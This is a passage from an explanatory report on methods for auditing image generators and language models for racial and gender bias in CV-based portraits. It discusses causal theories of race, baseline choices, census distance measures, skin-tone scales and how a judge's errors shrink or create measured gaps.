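The cause so far has been a name, which an auditor can change. Calling the result an effect of race is more controversial. The statistician Paul Holland argued that an experimenter must be able, in principle, to manipulate a cause, which seems to exclude a person's race. Wasow and Sen (2025) raise a second difficulty in their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*: "With race, everything is post-treatment". People have a race from birth, so their schooling, address and job history could all be consequences of it, and controlling for any of them risks the errors described above.

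Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid both difficulties by studying perceived race. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, dates the treatment from the moment the decision maker first perceives the trait. Anything settled before then, such as the applicant's degree, is background that a researcher can safely control for.

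Such a moment is hard to identify in an image generator, especially one that produces no intermediate text. Weinberger argues that researchers don't need this detail. They can conclude that an audit found discrimination without knowing how many people sat on a hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race. This argument is helpful for anyone auditing a closed system.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can manipulate. One of their designs measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue. The other uses variation within a group, such as differences in skin tone among people who all count as Black. An audit of portraits, in this framework, supplies one element, the name, and records which others the generator adds. Weinberger objects that the bundle metaphor does not explain why an audit uses particular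 names. Researchers choose Lakisha because the name conveys information about race, so it is a proxy for race, not a part of it.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes a more radical criticism in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The paper argues that race is a system of social meanings produced by history, including slavery and segregation, so changing an applicant's race changes what everything else on the CV means. An employer may read a high school diploma differently for a Black applicant, knowing how cities neglected Black schools. Two applicants in an audit with the same credentials on paper are therefore not identical apart from race.

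Kohler-Hausmann still considers audits valuable, but argues that they persuade people because most of us already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the design has isolated race. In one example that applies almost directly to portraits, a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for jobs wearing identical skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something else on a man. Similarly, a generator that put Black and white men in hoodies equally often would pass a statistical test, but viewers might not see the two sets of pictures as equivalent.

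In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say that before researchers control for a trait, they should state whether it is part of perceiving race or separate from it. Suppose prosecutors read that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutors would expect a Black suspect there but be surprised by a white one, so the shared location makes the suspects alike in one respect and different in another. Choosing which similarities matter requires a view about fair treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often present that choice as purely statistical.

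Those who replied accept much of this but still defend the causal test. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. The value of an original is a social convention, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether the price rises. But a researcher can change the label and see what buyers offer. Buyers respond to the label because, outside the experiment, it usually indicates whether a painting is authentic, just as a name usually indicates race.

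Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson and also because it is red. "Crimson" and "red" describe the same cause at different levels of detail, and nobody could change the colour from red to blue without changing the shade. Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way, as a higher-level description of features such as ancestry, appearance and social position. On this view, race can be a cause even though no one can change it without changing at least some of those features. A researcher has to specify which features make up race, and Mossé and colleagues agree that this involves moral judgement.

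For someone designing an audit, the most practical reply is Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*. Leavitt rejects an assumption shared by many on both sides, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Let v stand for an applicant's other traits and ȳ(z, v) for the average response to an applicant of race z with those traits. Leavitt defines two effects:

all-else-equal effect = Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] × ρ(v)

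all-else-within-race effect = Σ ȳ(1, v) × q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) × q₀(v)

The first compares people with the same traits and uses one set of weights, ρ, for both races. The second gives each race its own weights, q₁ and q₀, so that traits vary between the groups as they do in society. In the earlier example with DaQuan, Jabari, Irvin and Jake, the first is the 10-point gap with class held constant, and the second is the 18-point gap when each race had its own mix of names.

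The same randomised experiment can be used to estimate an all-else-equal effect or a within-race effect, and the choice can change the conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was clearly positive.

Leavitt also points out that when race reaches the decision maker only through a cue such as a name, the researcher controls only the cue. Other impressions change along with perceived race, depending on how the reader or the model associates them with race. The result is an effect of perceived race only for readers whose perception of race changes with the name. In an image generator with fixed seeds, an auditor can identify the runs where this happens, because the depicted race changes when the name does. The office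 example has 100 such runs.

### What should a generator draw for Lakisha?

One answer is that drawing a Black woman is a correct inference. In Wasow and Sen's slides, 89.87% of people with the surname Washington are Black and 5.16% are white. A fictitious applicant has no true race, so a portrait can be accurate only relative to real people with the name. By that standard, a Black face is the best single guess for Washington.

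Even when a generator correctly infers race from a name, the right set of portraits depends on what the user wants. A generator that draws every Washington as Black will match the race of about 90% of real people with the name. One that varies race in proportion to its distribution among Washingtons will match only about 81% (0.8987² + 0.0516², plus a negligible amount for other groups), but its portraits will represent the Washingtons better as a set. The first approach suits a user who wants one likely portrait, and the second suits a user who wants to see the range.

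Getting an applicant's race right also does not justify the other traits the model adds. ChatGPT correctly identified the applicants with female names as women, but nothing about the workforce justified making them younger. Economists have paid little attention to such errors. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2021) reports that fewer than 7% of empirical economics papers on discrimination consider whether the people who discriminate have false beliefs about the groups.

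A second answer is that using a name to decide which race to draw is biased, however accurate the guesses are on average. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants called Joshua are white and 200 are Black. A generator that draws them all as white is right 80% of the time, but all of its errors are Black applicants drawn as white. Guessing race from names can therefore be the most accurate policy available and still place nearly all the errors on one group.

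Whether it is discrimination to depict Emily as white and Lakisha as Black depends on the definition. Mossé and colleagues start from the common view that someone suffers direct discrimination only if they are treated worse than others because of their race. Being depicted as Black is not worse treatment than being depicted as white, so the difference in race does not meet that condition, though a shabbier jacket might. On this definition, an auditor should report depicted race as evidence that the generator recognised the cue, and look for unequal treatment in the traits that the name gives no reason to change. The definition fits less well if someone later shows the portraits to employers, who may treat the Black applicant worse because of a face the generator supplied.

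The third answer is that the system should decline to guess. The CV does not give the applicant's race, and the applicant may have preferred not to disclose it. Some text models already do this, such as the four that refused to judge social status from a surname in Abdullah X's study. When asked for a headshot, a system could first request a photo or a description.

A system that declines to guess a person's appearance from their name would have to do so for every name. If it drew Emily immediately but asked for more information before drawing Lakisha, it would be treating white-sounding names as normal and Black-sounding ones as a problem. Ignoring the name and drawing a face anyway wouldn't help, because the usual defaults would probably give Lakisha a white face. To avoid guessing, the system has to return an image without a face, such as a silhouette, or no image at all.

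## Choosing the comparison group

Suppose an auditor gives an image generator an accountant's CV 100 times, each time under the name Lakisha, and 43 of the portraits show a blazer. Whether 43 is low depends on the baseline, and the auditor would use different baselines to answer different questions.

| Lakisha's portraits compared with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same CV, named Emily | The effect of replacing Emily with Lakisha |
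| The same CV, no name | The effect of adding the name Lakisha to a nameless CV |
| The same CV, named Latoya | How much a change of name matters within one group |
| The same CV, named Lakisha, run again | How much the portraits vary by chance |
| Real people named Lakisha | How far the portraits are from a population |

### A name from another group

The standard audit compares Lakisha with Emily. If 67 of Emily's portraits show a blazer, the gap is 24 percentage points, and the names caused it because nothing else on the CV changed. But the gap is only relative, so it does not show whether Emily's name makes a blazer more likely or Lakisha's makes one less likely. It would also be zero if the generator depicted both women equally badly, for example by drawing both as teenage boys.

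Using Emily as the baseline also treats a white name as the norm. An auditor with names from several groups can instead compare each group with the average across all groups. Suppose the generator shows a blazer in 67% of images for white names, 61% for Asian names, 53% for Hispanic names and 43% for Black names. The average is 56%, so white names are 11 points above it and Black names 13 below. The gap between them is still 24 points, but the auditor no longer has to present it as a departure from how white applicants look.

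### The default person

Even when a CV has no name, a headshot has to show someone, so the generator produces a default portrait and the comparison isn't neutral. Memon and colleagues' anonymised CVs, for example, led mostly to pictures of men.

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial generators for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times each. Software classified about 96% of the people drawn by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as white, and 97% of those drawn by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Gemini defaulted to women (93.7%) and GPT to men (70.6%). Gemini's people looked 26.5 years old on average, and GPT's looked 31.7.

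These defaults would distort an audit that used a nameless CV as its baseline. Suppose both systems always draw a woman for the name Emily and a man for Greg, and that a nameless CV produces the same share of women in each system as Balestri's prompts did. Adding "Emily" would then raise the share of women by 6 percentage points in Gemini and 71 in GPT, while adding "Greg" would lower it by 94 points in Gemini and 29 in GPT. The auditor would conclude that the systems respond to the names very differently, even though both draw the same gender for each name.

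The default also changes with the wording. GPT drew men for 99.2% of "a human being" prompts but only 27.5% of "someone" prompts. An auditor can remove a name by deleting it, replacing it with initials or writing "the applicant", and each may produce a different default.

The job on the CV and the version of the model also matter. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five prompts per occupation, including "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per prompt with each model, 8,000 in total.

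| Model | Men | Average distance from 50% men, by occupation | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 62.0% |

The newest of these models drew the most women, but its gender splits within occupations were about as far from even as the oldest model's. It drew mostly women in seven of the ten jobs held mostly by women, compared with two to four in earlier versions. But it drew men in 98% of its pictures of pilots, up from 80% to 88%. The models also differed by job, drawing men in 35% to 42% of their pictures of nurses and 97% to 100% of their pictures of programmers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the default for one version or job applies to another.

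Gupta and Brown also report that the share of men varied more between wordings in the later models. Some of that variation is chance, because they had only 20 images per wording. Balestri's results, with 400 images per wording, are much stronger evidence that phrasing matters.

For a more recent comparison than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which dates from 2024, Gupta and Brown generated 100 images of five occupations with GPT-image-1, OpenAI's 2025 model. The results by occupation average 70% men (the paper's text gives 68.5%), against 84% for the Stable Diffusion models. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested the newer GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 on software-engineering prompts and found that both drew mostly men and favoured light skin when a picture showed one person. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for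 only 11 of 67 occupations.

A strong default can also weaken a cue that goes against it. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, each set describing one scene. One prompt left an attribute such as gender open, one specified the stereotypical version and one specified the opposite. They chose scenes in which the generator Qwen-Image tended towards the stereotype, so their results do not show how common such defaults are. When all three images from the open prompt matched the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. In 31% of the images for the opposite request, it drew the stereotype instead.

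A generator that ignores some explicit requests for a woman may also ignore a woman's name. If the portraits generated for "Lakisha" look much like those generated without a name, the generator may not have recognised the name, or it may have recognised it and still drawn its default.

### Nameless controls in text audits

Including any name can change how a model treats a CV. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had 13 versions of eight AI platforms rate three fictitious CVs from 1 to 100. Each CV appeared with Black, Hispanic and white names and, as a control, with the words "Name Redacted".

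Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the weakest CV lower with a name from any group than with no name. Averaged across men and women, the CV scored 19.8 points below the no-name control with Black names and 14.9 points below with white names. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse with the strongest CV, scoring it 4.1 points above the control with Black names and 4.8 points above with white names.

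An auditor who compared only Black names with the control would report that Gemini penalised Black applicants by 20 points and Claude rewarded them by 4. The difference between Black and white names is much smaller, and the control drops out of it:

(Black name − no name) − (white name − no name) = Black name − white name

This gives about −5 points for Gemini and −0.7 for Claude. Most of Gemini's penalty applied to white applicants too.

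Webster interprets the Gemini result as a reaction to the presence of a name, but it could also be a reaction to the control. "Name Redacted" indicates that someone has hidden the name, which might suggest a formal blind review and lead the model to give the CV a higher score. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found the same problem when they added names to CVs that had none. In JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, adding an Asian name moved candidates down the ranking by 0.38 places on average. Adding a white name moved them down by 0.24, so only 0.14 places can reflect the difference between Asian and white names. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore advise comparing each group's result with the reference group's.

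A group of CVs without names is still the right baseline for testing what happens to applicants who remove their names before uploading a CV. In a portrait audit, it would show what kind of person the image generator is likely to depict for them.

### Placebo swaps and repeated runs

Scoring the same CVs repeatedly shows how much results differ without any change of group, which comparisons with a nameless CV or a name from another group don't show. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 unchanged CVs in seven separate runs. They ranked the CVs for each of 11 jobs and compared the top five in each run with the top five by average score. In a typical run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna left out 29.6% of the candidates who were in the top five by average score, compared with 18.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

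They then added a name or a demographic label to each CV. Depending on the cue, this removed 24.5% to 50.0% of the original top five from GPT-6 Luna's shortlists and 3.7% to 14.8% from GPT-6.1 Sol's. Without the repeated runs, a reader might attribute all of these changes to the cues. The comparison is only approximate, because a repeated run rescored every candidate, while a cue test rescored only one. That may be why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists seemed to change less with a demographic cue than with no cue.

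Repeating a run does not show how sensitive a model is to small edits. Laya, another model that returns probabilities, gave identical scores in all seven runs, but adding one line to a CV pushed 11.8% to 23.5% of its shortlisted candidates out of the top five. This happened with the reference groups' names and labels too.

An image generator with a fixed seed can produce the same portrait from the same CV every time. Repeated runs then show no variation, even though a trivial change to the text might alter the picture considerably. An auditor who uses fixed seeds therefore also needs placebo swaps, which are changes to the CV that shouldn't affect the result. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), an audit of text models in hiring, used swaps between white women's names as a baseline for swaps between white and Black women's names. It also tested changes unrelated to names, such as swapping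 random characters and replacing line breaks with spaces.

A placebo swap should alter the text about as much as the real swap does. Emily and Anne are both common names, so exchanging them may change the output less than replacing Emily with the rarer Lakisha, even if race has no effect. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* matched names by how often they appeared in a large collection of training text.

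Suppose that changing Emily to Anne shifts the share of portraits with a blazer by 6 percentage points, and changing Lakisha to Latoya shifts it by 8. A 24-point gap between Emily and Lakisha is then much larger than the effect of changing names within either group, although an auditor would want many such pairs before relying on the result. If the placebo swaps within each group had shifted the share by 20 points, the same gap would be poor evidence of a difference between the groups.

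A large placebo difference may be a real effect rather than noise, however. In the earlier invented example, swapping DaQuan for Jabari changed the share of images showing a jacket and tie by 20 points because the names suggested different classes. An auditor who dismissed that as random variation would miss a class bias.

### Measuring distance from the census

The baselines so far all come from the generator itself, but an auditor can also compare its portraits with real people. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They based their prompts on occupations, places and surnames, which US courts and agencies accept as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. A typical prompt was for "a person with the last name Chen" in the style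 of an ID photo. They chose 50 prompts of each kind so that every racial group was heavily represented in some of them. Each generator produced 100 images per prompt, for a total of 45,000.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the people in the images into white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other. Two members of the team also classified 300 of the images. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463, partly because Gemini labelled some people Hispanic whom the humans labelled white. The results for Hispanic people are therefore much less reliable than those for the other groups.

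To compare the portraits with census data, Mucher and colleagues used the total variation distance. If P(r) is the share of portraits showing race r and Q(r) is that race's share in the census,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)|

The sum runs over all the racial categories. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Take an invented surname whose bearers are 60% Black, 30% white and 10% other, and a generator whose portraits are 20% Black, 75% white and 5% other:

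TVD = ½ (|0.20 − 0.60| + |0.75 − 0.30| + |0.05 − 0.10|) = ½ (0.40 + 0.45 + 0.05) = 0.45

This means the generator would have to change the person's race in 45 of every 100 portraits to match the census. The distance does not show which races are overrepresented or underrepresented. Because of chance, it is also slightly above zero even for a perfect generator. With 100 portraits and a true split of 60% to 40%, the average distance would be about 0.04.

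The average distances were:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux and Imagen are almost equally far from the census overall, and Stable Diffusion is clearly further. But Stable Diffusion drew too few white people, while Flux and Imagen drew too many. Stable Diffusion also drew far too many Asian people for some prompts, such as "a CEO". All three drew too few Black people. Of Imagen's 15,000 portraits, Gemini classified only 172 as Black, or 1.1%. Imagen did not reach the census share of Black people for any prompt where that share was above 5%.

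The surname averages hide large differences between names. Schmidt, Chen and Kim had distances below 0.1 in all three generators. Mucher and colleagues found that the generators were more accurate for surnames closely tied to a national origin. For surnames more common among Black Americans, such as Charles, the generators consistently drew too few Black people. This is a problem for portrait audits that compare Black and white applicants, because a surname that produces mostly white faces is a weak cue that an applicant is Black. If a generator dressed Charles and Schmidt alike, that might only mean it had drawn two white men.

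Portraits that closely match the census are not necessarily varied. Mucher and colleagues used face-recognition software to measure how much more alike the faces within a group were than faces from different groups. Imagen's faces for the surname Kim were among the most alike, although their race matched the census closely. Stable Diffusion, the furthest from the census, had the widest range of skin tones. The University of Virginia team has put its method online as *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, which generates 15,000 images for each model a user tests.

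### Which population?

A population statistic can look more objective than it is. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine US figures for janitors (29% women) and for maids and housekeepers (89% women) into a weighted average of 46%. The Stable Diffusion models drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners. That is 9 to 21 percentage points below the share for janitors, and 69 to 81 points below the share for maids and housekeepers.

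Two audits compared images generated for "scientist" with different statistics. Gupta and Brown used a US workforce that is 48% women, while *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* used a figure of about 30%. Women made up 32% of the scientists drawn by Meta's Emu, which is close to the second figure but 16 points below the first.

A CV makes the choice harder because it gives a name and an occupation together. If surname and occupation are unrelated within each racial group, an auditor can combine the two statistics:

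P(race | surname, job) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | job) ÷ P(race)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose that a population is 13% Black and 87% white, that half the people with a certain surname are Black, and that 5% of lawyers are Black. The formula gives 26% as the expected share of Black people among lawyers with that surname. Using the surname alone would give 50%, and using the occupation alone would give 5%.

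Censuses don't record how attractive people are, so Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, used photographs of real people as the baseline to test whether generators make people unusually attractive. Their prompts did not mention looks. Human raters scored the faces from each of 23 generators higher than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a scale from 1 to 7. On automated measures of attractiveness, generated faces also scored higher on average than ordinary photographs, but lower than a collection of professional fashion models. The same faces can therefore count as too attractive or not attractive enough, depending on which photographs represent the public.

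Alvero and colleagues also compared generated and photographed faces within each racial group, which removes any constant tendency of the scoring software to favour white faces. The generated faces' advantage over photographs was still 0.45 to 0.73 standard deviations larger for white faces than for Black faces. In a portrait audit, comparing two names would cancel out good looks shared by every arm, but not an advantage for white faces.

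### Matching the census or treating names alike

A generator can match the census and still treat two names very differently. Suppose that people called Washington are 90% Black, 5% white and 5% other, and people called Schmidt are 1% Black, 95% white and 4% other. One generator follows these proportions exactly, and another draws everyone as white. Total variation distance can measure how far the racial mix of each name's portraits is from the census, and how far the two names' mixes are from each other.

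| Generator | Washington, distance from census | Schmidt, distance from census | Distance between the two names' portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the census | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Draws everyone as white | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

The generator that follows the census is perfectly accurate, but it fails a test of equal treatment on depicted race. The generator that draws everyone as white passes that test, even though it depicts nearly everyone named Washington as the wrong race.

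No generator can pass both tests with these names. The two census distributions are 0.90 apart, so the three distances in each row must add up to at least 0.90. Once they add up to exactly 0.90, making the portraits for Washington and Schmidt more alike makes at least one set less accurate. Mucher and colleagues do not recommend demographic accuracy as the goal. They point out that about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and that pictures reproducing this figure could reinforce the exclusion behind it.

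This conflict does not arise with clothes. If the generator that follows the census puts Schmidt in a blazer and Washington in a T-shirt for the same CV, comparing the two names would reveal a difference that a comparison with the census would miss.

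## Measuring the traits in generated portraits

A callback is the employer's own yes-or-no decision, so the researcher only has to count it. With a portrait, a person or model, called the judge, first has to decide whether the jacket is a blazer, how dark the skin is and whether the applicant looks 30 or 45. If the judge makes more mistakes in one arm than in the other, the result can look exactly like bias in the generator.

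### What each judge can see

| Judge | What it takes in | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | The whole picture | A label or score for any trait | They disagree, and they have stereotypes of their own |
| Vision-language models, which read pictures and text | The whole picture and a written question | A label or score for any trait | They may share human stereotypes, and sometimes refuse or give unusable answers |
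| Colour measurement | The pixels that software identifies as skin | Numbers for lightness and hue | It confuses dark skin with dim light |
| Embedding distance | The whole picture or the face, as a list of numbers | One number for how alike two pictures are | It doesn't show which trait differs |

Many audits use a face classifier, a smaller model trained only to label gender, race or age. The choice of classifier matters because some are much less accurate than others. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared three on 40,000 generated images whose prompts specified demographic attributes. FairFace labelled gender correctly 99.2% of the time, DeepFace 81.3% and InsightFace 77.5%.

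*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that FairFace identified race correctly 95.7% of the time and DeepFace 87.7%. The test left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. The classifier in Mucher and colleagues' surname audit was also least reliable for Hispanic people. The test faces came from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". Faces generated from a name alone may be less clear-cut, so accuracy on them could be lower.

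Embeddings let an auditor compare two sets of portraits without listing traits in advance, though the features they capture depend on the software. Mucher and colleagues compared both faces and whole pictures, using CLIP embeddings for the whole pictures to reflect overall appearance, style and composition. Imagen's portraits of Asian people were more similar to each other than to those of other groups, by 0.106 for whole pictures and 0.083 for faces. The researchers take the larger gap for whole pictures as a sign that the generator was repeating a style of photo more than a type of face, although the two scales may not be strictly comparable.

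Embeddings can also be worse at telling people apart in some groups. Imagen's darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for somewhat lighter ones. There were only 40 of the darkest faces, and some of the similarity may come from the face-recognition software. Balestri cites tests by the US standards agency NIST, which found that such software wrongly matches different people far more often in some demographic groups than in others.

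### The Monk scale

The Monk Skin Tone scale, created by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten categories, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Each has a reference colour, shown as a flat patch or a shaded sphere, and the judge picks the one that best matches the person. Many researchers now prefer it to the older Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to ultraviolet light and distinguishes poorly between darker tones.

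In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested the Monk scale on photos of 19 people in varied lighting. Trained annotators in five countries gave 25 ratings per image. Their median rating was within one step of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 steps away, in both good and poor lighting.

Individual ratings are much less dependable. In Matias, Lobo and colleagues' (2026) *Skin Tone in the Wild*, pairs of annotators chose the same category only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step 88% of the time. Ratings also depend on where the annotators live. Schumann and colleagues found that professional photographers in India tended to rate one subject between 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7. They recommend ten ratings for a difficult image, two from each of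 five regions, instead of the usual three. In a portrait audit, the same mix of raters should also rate the portraits for both names. If Indian raters saw Emily's portraits and American raters saw Lakisha's, the audit could find a skin-tone gap between identical sets of pictures.

### Lightness and lighting

Colour measurement avoids disagreement between raters. Software finds the skin in a picture and converts its colour to CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look about equally different to the human eye. It has one value for lightness (L*), one for red against green (a*) and one for yellow against blue (b*). L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. For all but the darkest colours,

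L* = 116 × ∛(Y ÷ Yₙ) − 16

where Y is the brightness of the skin in the picture and Yₙ is the brightness of pure white. Halving the light on a face halves Y. A light-skinned face with an L* of 65 then drops to 48, and a darker one with an L* of 40 drops to 28. If a generator put Emily in a bright studio and Lakisha in a dim room, the measurement would show darker skin for Lakisha even if the two women had the same complexion.

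Lighting misleads people too. Matias and colleagues point out that someone whose skin belongs in category 10 can look like a 3 under intense light. But a person can use the rest of the picture to correct for the lighting, and so can some models. Matias and colleagues tested classifiers on four outside sets of photos. One that used only colour features chose the right category 7% to 18% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A model that saw the whole picture was right 26% to 64% of the time.

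When auditors convert pixel colours into Monk categories, as Balestri and *GLEaN* (2026) do, a close match between a pixel and a reference colour is less exact than it appears. The scale's reference colours were defined under uncalibrated lighting, according to *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026).

Another common measure, the individual typology angle, combines lightness with yellowness:

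ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

*True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) took skin colours from 827 photographs of real people, applied them to a digital character and rendered it under three kinds of lighting. It measured skin tone as an angle, with higher angles for lighter skin. For the darkest skin, the typical error was 11 degrees when the lighting imitated the original photo and 54 degrees under frontal studio light. For the lightest skin, the error was about the same under all three kinds of lighting.

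Some of that difference comes from the formula. Suppose b* is 15 and stronger lighting adds 20 points to L*. Raising L* from 35 to 55 changes the angle by 63 degrees, while raising it from 70 to 90 changes the angle by only 16. Reporting L* directly avoids this distortion, but not the effect of the lighting itself.

Balestri tried to remove that effect by using the brightest part of the background as a reference for white and masking out eyes, lips and facial hair. For "a person", Gemini's portraits still came out more than 1.6 Monk steps darker than GPT's. Software had classified nearly everyone in both sets as white, so race labels alone would have missed the difference. But Gemini drew mostly women and GPT mostly men, and Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which makes skin measure as darker, while the men often had cooler, harsher lighting. An audit comparing portraits of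 Emily and Greg could also record make-up as darker skin.

A researcher could measure a real applicant's skin tone directly, but an invented applicant exists only as pixels, so the auditor can measure only the colour on the screen and the complexion that viewers attribute to the person. Reporting both shows whether a gap depends on the lighting.

### How a judge's errors shrink a gap

For a trait with two values, such as blazer or no blazer, two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real blazers that the judge records as blazers. Specificity is the share of other outfits that the judge correctly records as something else. If θ is the true share of portraits with a blazer, the recorded share p is

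p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this equation for language models that grade answers, and it applies equally to portraits. When the judge is equally accurate in both arms, subtracting one arm's equation from the other's gives

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 67% of Emily's portraits and 43% of Lakisha's show a blazer, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both names. The judge records blazers in 66.9% of Emily's portraits (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.2) and 50.1% of Lakisha's (0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.2). The multiplier is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the true gap of 24 points appears as 16.8 points. Error rates that are the same for both names can greatly shrink the measured gap, but they cannot produce a gap when the true rates are equal.

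An auditor can reverse the shrinkage by having people label a sample of the portraits, using those labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and solving the equation for θ:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s. It works badly when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result as the denominator, known as Youden's J, approaches zero. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it cannot remove mistakes that people and the model share.

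### How a judge's errors create a gap

A face classifier's accuracy can depend on the gender and expression of the person shown. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested DeepFace on images of people generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace classified women correctly 68.7% of the time when the prompt described them as happy, but only 11.3% of the time when it described them as unhappy. It classified men correctly at least 98.5% of the time. If a generator drew only women for two names but made one set look unhappier, DeepFace's labels would show a large gender difference caused only by expression.

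This also affects results that don't involve comparing names. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to find that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men (76.4% across the four versions). They argue that only an implausibly large and consistent error could explain such a figure. But DeepFace's errors on Stable Diffusion faces are consistent, since it mostly mistakes women for men. If it made errors as often on their images as on the "happy" faces, the corrected share of men would be about 67%, still a clear majority. One of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which suggests a lower error rate, but two errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

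Errors that depend on race are more dangerous for a name audit, because the name usually changes the depicted race. Suppose that half the people a generator draws look over 40, whatever their race. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for white faces, but a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for Black faces. It will record 55% of the white people as over 40 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) but only 45% of the Black people (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). If 90% of Emily's portraits and 10% of Lakisha's show a white woman, and the rest show a Black woman, the judge will record Emily as over 40 in 54% of her portraits and Lakisha in 46% of hers, even though the generator makes both look over 40 equally often.

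Evidence on whether age estimates vary by race is mixed. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019) found the largest errors for African Americans when software estimated people's real ages, but the smallest when it estimated how old they looked. Earlier research described in *Hierarchical Attention-based Age Estimation and Bias Estimation* (2021) found no consistent effect of ethnicity, though estimates were more accurate for men than for women. An invented person has only an apparent age, so errors in estimating real age have little relevance to generated portraits. General-purpose models can now estimate age without special training, as *VLAgeBench* (2026) found, but an auditor would have to check their errors for each group.

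Competence is even harder to measure, because there are no facts about an invented person to check a rating against. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked vision-language models questions such as "Does the person look affectionate?" and found that the chance of a yes differed significantly across the ten Monk categories. If a judge rates Black faces as less competent, an audit may attribute the judge's bias to the generator. Auditors can check for this by giving the judge versions of a single photo edited to change only race, like those of Chen and colleagues, and seeing whether the rating changes.

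### Blind rating and calibration by group

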